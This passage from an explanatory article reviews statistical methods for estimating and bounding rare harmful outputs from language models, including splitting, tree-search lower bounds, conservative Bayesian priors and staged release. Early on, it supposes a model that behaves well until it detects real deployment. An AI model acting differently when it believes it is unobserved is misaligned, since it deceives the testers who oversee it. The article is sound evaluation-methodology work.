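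Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if the search finds no triggering input. As an extreme case, they describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code computed from its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular code, but easy to estimate how often that code occurs by treating the output as random.

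Similarly, testers might never find the input that triggers bad behavior in a model that behaves well until it sees convincing evidence of real deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest building an input distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in deployment, then estimating the chance of catastrophic behavior across it. Their experiments are far from this, because they cover only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent.

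### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the same benchmark and adds a method called splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure happens once in a million inputs, a tester can look for six levels of increasing danger, each reached by one in ten cases from the level before. The tester can estimate each of these chances from perhaps 1,000 cases, and multiplying the six gives one in a million.

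The procedure works on activations instead of text:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draw a population from it.
2. Score each activation by how far the chosen token is from being the model's most likely output.
3. Set a threshold that only the best-scoring part of the population passes, and record the share that passes.
4. Discard the rest, copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
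5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the chosen token wins, then multiply the recorded shares.

The estimate can be wrong if the fitted distribution does not match the real activations. The search may also reach activations that no text produces.

On the benchmark, importance sampling often found no triggering inputs for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Extrapolation from recombined activations never returned zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closest to the true values on average, although its errors varied more from token to token.

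Which of these is best depends on what an underestimate costs. Suppose the true rate is one in 10 million. Method A always gives one in a million, ten times too high. Method B is exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half. The table scores both with two measures of error, where lower is better:

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in powers of ten | 1.0 | 0.5 |
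| Itakura-Saito loss | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The squared error penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally, so B scores better. The Itakura-Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. It penalizes a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, so A scores better.

The same reversal occurred in the experiments. Splitting did best or tied for best when both kinds of error were weighted equally, but extrapolation did better than splitting when underestimates were weighted much more heavily. The paper suggests that someone auditing for catastrophic risk may prefer extrapolation because it errs on the high side, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may prefer splitting.

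The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by using the true rates to adjust the estimates, but a developer would not have the true rates in practice. The newer paper uses a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

Even if a method tends to overestimate failure rates on a benchmark, its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds. The paper describes splitting as "not a formal safety-certification method" and recommends combining its estimates with tests on real inputs. Nobody has shown that the rankings hold for models with more than four layers.

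### A proven lower bound for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates of this kind have no guarantees. They compute a bound that is certain to be correct, but it is a lower bound on the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt.

Every possible response to the prompt is a path through a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. If the grader judges the beginning of a response harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful. It searches the tree for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Since the search can miss harmful branches but never counts one twice, the sum can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response.

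Steering again speeds up the search. The method explores branches that are fairly likely and whose activations are close to a direction associated with harmful answers. If the direction is poorly chosen, the bound is still correct but less useful.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it contained one of three ingredient names. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least about 1 in 1.7 million at one temperature setting. The same number of tokens is enough for only about 73 ordinary responses. None was harmful, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the harmful-response rate ran from zero to 4.9%.

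Together, the proven lower bound and the statistical upper bound give a verdict on some claims about this prompt and leave others open:

| Claim about harmful responses to the prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They never occur | Refuted |
| At most 1 in 10 million | Refuted |
| At most 1 in a million | Open |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | Open |
| At most 1 in 20 | Supported, with 95% confidence |

A lower bound refutes any claim that the rate is below it, but it can't support a claim that the rate is low, because the true rate could be anywhere above the bound. A longer search would raise the bound and refute more claims, but it would never confirm the ones that remain. Even a lower bound of zero is no evidence of safety. The method returned zero for another model, Phi-4, at its lowest temperature, which shows only that the search found no harmful branch within its budget.

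Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that a model "cannot be certified for safety", which follows only if safety means that harm is impossible. For Phi-4, the highest lower bound on the probability of a harmful response in their main experiment was about 3 in 100 trillion. At exactly that rate, people would have to send the prompt more than 30 trillion times to expect one harmful response. This result is compatible with any safety claim that has a realistic tolerance for harm, though the true rate could be far higher than the bound.

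The lower bound also shrinks when a developer applies it to a whole deployment. If one query in 100,000 is the Llama prompt, its bound implies an overall failure rate of at least 6 in a trillion, or 0.00006 expected harmful outputs in 10 million queries. The bound can therefore refute a claim about a deployment's failure rate only if the prompt is common or attackers would repeat it.

In principle, the same tree could give a guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate. The developer would add up the probabilities of the complete harmless responses and subtract the total from one. But to prove a rate below one in a million, the search would have to find harmless responses that make up more than 99.9999% of the model's probability, which is spread over an enormous number of different wordings.

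### Comparison with the binomial bound

Only the binomial method gives an upper bound on the failure rate across all queries. The others answer different questions:

| Method | What it gives | Main assumption | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Upper bound on p, with stated confidence | Independent trials that represent deployment | Any system that testers can run |
| Straight line (Jones and colleagues) | Forecast of the highest elicitation probabilities and of total risk | A straight tail, and no risky kind of query missing from the test | Claude models from 2024; eleven more in the 2026 test |
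| Sampling from an unsafe model (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate of harm probability for one query | The unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm | Five small open models |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Estimate of how often random inputs give a chosen token | The search finds triggering inputs | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | The same | The two parts are independent | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers |
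| Splitting (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*) | The same | The fitted distribution matches real activations | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Certain lower bound for one prompt | Harmful beginnings stay harmful | Small open models |

All of these methods need a reliable grader or an exact definition of the harmful output, but they differ in the access they require. The binomial bound needs only the model's responses, so an outside auditor can compute it. Most of the other methods need the model's token probabilities, and several need its activations, which companies rarely share for their commercial models.

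A developer can combine some of these methods. They can use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for harm in any wording, then use the straight line to extrapolate to a larger deployment. The result is still a forecast, and it accumulates the errors of both steps.

A developer can also check the straight line on existing data. With 3,000 measured queries, the developer can fit the line to a random 300, forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 2,700, and repeat with different random splits. If the forecasts are often too low over this ninefold step, there is little reason to trust a forecast for 10 million queries. Accurate forecasts would show that the line fits the kinds of query in the test, but the check can't detect a kind that is missing from all 3,000.

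The forecast is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If it predicts that 10 million queries will probably include some with a 16% chance of serious harm, the developer has reason to delay the release and examine the riskiest test queries, even though none has produced a failure yet. If it predicts a rate of one in a billion, the developer can report that figure with its assumptions, but the upper bound from the 3,000 trials without a failure is still one in 1,000.

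## Adding prior evidence and staged release

A developer who needs to claim a rate well below one in 1,000 can run a longer test, but for serious harms the test soon becomes too long to run. The developer can instead use evidence from outside the test, or release the model to a few users first and learn from them. Engineers who build software for aircraft and reactors studied both approaches after working out how little they could show by testing alone.

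### How long testing alone would take

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system that fails with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before its first failure, which would take over a million years with a single copy on a test bench, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would require those 10,000 copies to run three times as long, or 342 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

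Even when programmers fix each failure as it appears, reaching a very low failure rate can take decades of testing. In one program, repairs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs before the program failed less than once in a billion hours. Finding the last of these would take 22 billion test inputs on average, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. For five other programs, the figure was between 19 and 66 years.

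Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so each repair improves the program less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The 275 million miles mentioned earlier for self-driving cars are based on the method in a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *Certified Control* (2021) compares that distance with the 20 million miles that Waymo, a self-driving car company, claimed to have driven. Even with no deaths, 20 million miles would give an upper bound of 15 fatal events per 100 million miles, about 14 times the rate for human drivers.

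Although a language model is much easier to copy than a car, a developer who tested one million responses a day would still need more than eight years to collect the 3 billion trials without a failure needed to bound the rate at one in a billion. The developer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims such a low rate must have strong reasons to believe it before the test. In the simplest version of their formula, the prior belief counts as extra hours of failure-free running that nobody observed. After 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, even odds of another million hours without a failure would require a prior worth 999,000 hours. In the running example, even odds of no harmful output in 10 million queries would require a prior worth about 9,997,000 clean trials.

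### What a clean run does to belief

The contribution of the test itself is easiest to see by comparing two possible failure rates. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result at the higher rate, divided by its chance at the lower rate. For n clean trials, it is

[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]^n

Multiplying the odds on the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For 520 prompts with no failures, the size of AdvBench, and rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, Kaur calculates a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would now give the lower rate a probability of 56%, so the run barely helps distinguish the two rates.

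Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. A clean run is the best result for a developer who wants to claim safety, so the ceiling here is 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Relabeling or regrouping the same results cannot raise it.

The table shows how the ceiling depends on the rate. In each row, the lower rate is half the higher one and the test has 520 prompts. The last column shows the effect of a single failure:

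| Higher rate | Shift in the odds after no failures | Shift in the odds after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times toward the lower rate | 6.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times toward the lower rate | 1.8 times toward the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times toward the lower rate | 1.5 times toward the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times toward the lower rate | 1.95 times toward the higher rate |
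| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times toward the lower rate | 1.99 times toward the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm is common, and weaker when it is rare. That is true of the size of the shift, but in the first two rows both results are evidence for the lower rate. At a rate of one in 100, for example, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

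The ceiling also depends on which two rates the assessor compares. Kaur always sets a rate against a fraction of itself, usually half, because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. Other comparisons give different answers:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Shift after 520 clean trials | Shift after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | Zero | 1.7 times | 20 times |
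| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 143 times | Over a trillion times |
| 1 in 100,000 | Zero | 1.005 times | 1.03 times |

A developer could therefore make the same clean run look like weak or strong evidence by choosing the rates. But whatever the lower rate, a clean run of n trials can count against a rate p by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p)^n, which is the factor when the lower rate is zero. For 3,000 trials and a rate of one in 1,000, that is about 20. This restates the rule of three, since a model at the 95% bound has a 5% chance, or one in 20, of a clean run. In the last row, 3,000 clean trials are almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000, whatever the lower rate.

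Outside evidence becomes more valuable as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose a developer has independent evidence that favors the lower of two possible failure rates by a factor of 10. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, that evidence replaces 4,602 trials without a failure. If they are one in a billion and one in 2 billion, it replaces 4.6 billion.

### Starting from a partial prior

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are conventional choices, but they lead to very different predictions after a test with no failures. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example, "I am 50% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000." Of the many priors that fit this statement,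 the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the failure rate is at most some value e. The claim is that the rate is at most p, which is higher than e. The least favorable prior takes two steps to find:

1. The share θ must lie somewhere between zero and e. A clean run supports it least if all of it sits at e, where a clean run has a chance of (1 − e)^n.
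2. The remaining share, 1 − θ, can lie anywhere above e. It does the most damage just above p, where it contradicts the claim but still has the best chance of surviving the test, (1 − p)^n.

After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − e)^n / [θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the running example, suppose θ is 50%, e is one in 10,000 and p is one in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, (1 − e)^n is 0.741 and (1 − p)^n is 0.050, so the confidence rises from 50% to 94%.

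The same 3,000 trials add almost no confidence when the harm is rarer. If the target is one in a million and e is again a tenth of it, one in 10 million, they raise the confidence from 50% to only 50.07%. If e had stayed at one in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence would be zero, however long the test. The assessor has given no reason to believe in any rate below e, so the whole share θ could sit at e, which is above the target.

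Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate it for cars, with a human rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles and a design goal 100 times safer. The formula above reproduces their results of 69 million and 476 million miles. In the other two columns, e is a tenth of the target:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most e | Chat model, target 1 in 1,000 | Self-driving car, as safe as human drivers | Catastrophic harm, target 1 in a billion |
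|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 trials | 476 million miles | 5.7 billion trials |
| 50% | 3,270 trials | 273 million miles | 3.3 billion trials |
| 90% | 830 trials | 69 million miles | 830 million trials |
| Rule of three, no prior | 2,995 trials | 275 million miles | 3.0 billion trials |

Even 90% confidence before testing that the model meets a much stricter goal shortens the test by a factor of only about four. This saves a chat model developer a few thousand trials, but 830 million trials are still too many for most tests. For catastrophic harms, the assessor has to be close to 95% confident from prior evidence alone.

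The theorem also covers tests with failures, where the worst case is severe. If one of the 3,000 trials fails and the true rate might be as low as one in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence in a rate below one in 1,000 drops from 94% to 16%. A failure in 3,000 trials would be unlikely at a rate of one in 100,000, so it counts heavily against the assessor's favorable belief. If the rate might be zero, the guaranteed confidence is also zero, because a single failure rules out a rate of zero.

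A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another, as Salako and Muhammad point out. For example, an assessor with the original 50% belief might want to know the chance that the next 1,000 queries will all be harmless. The prior used above, with half its weight at one in 1,000, gives 87%, but the true worst-case prior puts that half at about one in 2,100 and gives 84%. A model with this lower rate is more likely to pass the test and then fail in use. An assessor who reuses a worst-case prior for a new question can therefore be too optimistic without noticing.

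### What could justify a strong prior

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with the share of similar systems that, after similar verification, proved free of safety faults in long use. The assessor would lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after failure-free simulations. For a car, much of the confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the vehicle. Such a system can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods.

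A language model can have safeguards of this kind for some harms. If ordinary software outside the model blocks every payment above $100, a developer can have a strong prior that the model will not send anyone $1 million. That software provides no evidence about whether the model will give dangerous instructions in an answer. A monitor that reads answers would provide some, but such monitors are usually language models too, and nobody can verify them the way they can verify ordinary software.

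The developer could also use earlier models as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform-prior formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. By this formula, the method needs eight successes in a row to have a 90% chance of succeeding again. Each of the eight models would need a known failure rate below e. If e is one in 10,000, this requires about 30,000 graded queries with no failures for each model, which a large service could collect. If e is one in 10 billion, it requires about 30 billion for each model.

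The formula also treats the new model as another draw from the same population. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software projects are, and thought the formula was probably too optimistic. New AI models are often released because they have new abilities, which makes comparing them with earlier models even harder.

Redundancy can justify a strong prior only with evidence that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on every output. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If failures are independent, the chance of a system failure is about one in 93 million per hour. Without that assumption, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

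Combining several weak sources of evidence helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that had passed a long test without failure and was built using a development method with a record of success. They expected the two together to justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Kaur suggests working out an evidential ceiling for other kinds of evidence, including studies of an AI model's internal workings and trials of how much it helps people. Each kind would need its own statistical model, which Kaur leaves to future work.

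### Confidence in a whole argument

A prior for a frontier model would usually rest on an argument with many parts, and doubts about those parts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify these doubts in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined part of a safety case about cyber misuse, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

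They calculate the overall confidence in two ways. One multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit however the doubts are related. For seven components with equal confidence in each, the results are:

| Confidence in each component | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
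|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Reaching 95% confidence overall therefore requires 99.3% confidence in every component, and these components are only a small fragment of a full case. Barrett and colleagues think that such confidence would be very hard to reach, particularly for judgments about the future. They note that this result applies when every component has to hold, and that several different arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence.

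The component figures are hard to justify because experts who estimate them may disagree and may not show their reasoning. The paper proposes replacing the experts with a panel of language models in a structured forecasting exercise. Other people could then reproduce the estimates and inspect the reasoning behind them, but the estimates might still be inaccurate because models with similar training could share the same blind spot.

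The same arithmetic limits the 94% confidence from the partial prior, which holds only if the trials were independent, the grader worked and the test resembled deployment. If the developer is 90% confident that all three conditions hold, and gives the claim no credit otherwise, overall confidence falls to 84%. More clean trials can raise the 94% but not the 90%.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release offers another source of evidence. The developer gives the model to a small group and expands access only if no failures are observed. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a version by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to put a lower bound on the probability that the next period of operation will be free of failures. Early stages are short to limit the risk, and each stage without a failure supports a longer one.

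Suppose a developer is 90% confident before any test that the model's failure rate is practically zero, and assumes nothing about the rate in the other 10% of cases. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance that the first release stage, the next 3,000 queries, will also be clean is at least 97.4%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability falls entirely on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. A model with that rate has a 49% chance of passing the test and the same chance of then completing the stage without a failure. If the stage is clean, the total reaches 6,000 clean queries, and the same 97.4% minimum applies to the next 6,000. After 12 clean stages, each doubling the total, the model has handled more than 10 million queries without a failure.

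If the developer released the model for all 10 million queries at once, the guaranteed chance of no failure would be 90%. This is the developer's initial confidence, and the 3,000 trials add almost nothing to it.

Stages do not make a completely clean deployment more likely, because the model's failure rate stays the same. What they change is the damage if the developer was wrong. Suppose that the true rate is one in 10,000. The developer reviews all answers at the end of each stage and withdraws the model for good after detecting any failure. The table gives the average number of harmful outputs in deployment by then:

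| Release plan after 3,000 clean trials | Reviewers catch every failure | Reviewers catch 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million queries at once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each stage makes the record 10 times longer | 4.5 | 37 |
| Each stage doubles the record | 1.6 | 15 |

The last column shows why staged release depends on detection. If reviewers miss failures, a stage can appear to have had none, and the developer then uses that false record to justify a larger stage. Late detection has a similar effect. If a fraud victim notices the loss after two months and each stage lasts a week, the model could be eight stages further on before anyone learns of the failure.

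The second condition is that the developer can tolerate the failures. An average of 1.6 wrong delivery fees is harmless, but an average of 1.6 mass-casualty events is unacceptable, even though it is far below 1,000. For catastrophic harms, the early stages have to limit the damage any one failure can do, for instance by withholding tools or requiring a person to approve the model's actions. The developer can then count blocked attempts as failures and stop before one succeeds. Lifting these restrictions starts a new stage, which the record supports much less than it appears to, because the evidence covers only the restricted model.

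Early users may also differ from later ones. Employees and trusted testers rarely attack the model, so 100,000 clean queries from them provide little evidence about how it will behave in a public release. In the earlier formulas, w or π is large when the audience changes. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing early users at random from the people who will eventually have access, or by including paid attackers at every stage.

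The model must also stay the same from stage to stage, which is hard to do while fixing the problems found at each stage. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to updated systems by using what the assessor knows about how the old and new failure rates are related. If the assessor can't defend any such relation, they must restart the count from zero.

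In an example from July 2026, limited internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model exposed failures that the evaluations had missed. Someone who had based a strong prior on those evaluations would have been too confident, and the limited use corrected that while fewer people depended on the model. But if the developer pauses use and then changes the model or its safeguards to fix such failures, it also has to start a new record.
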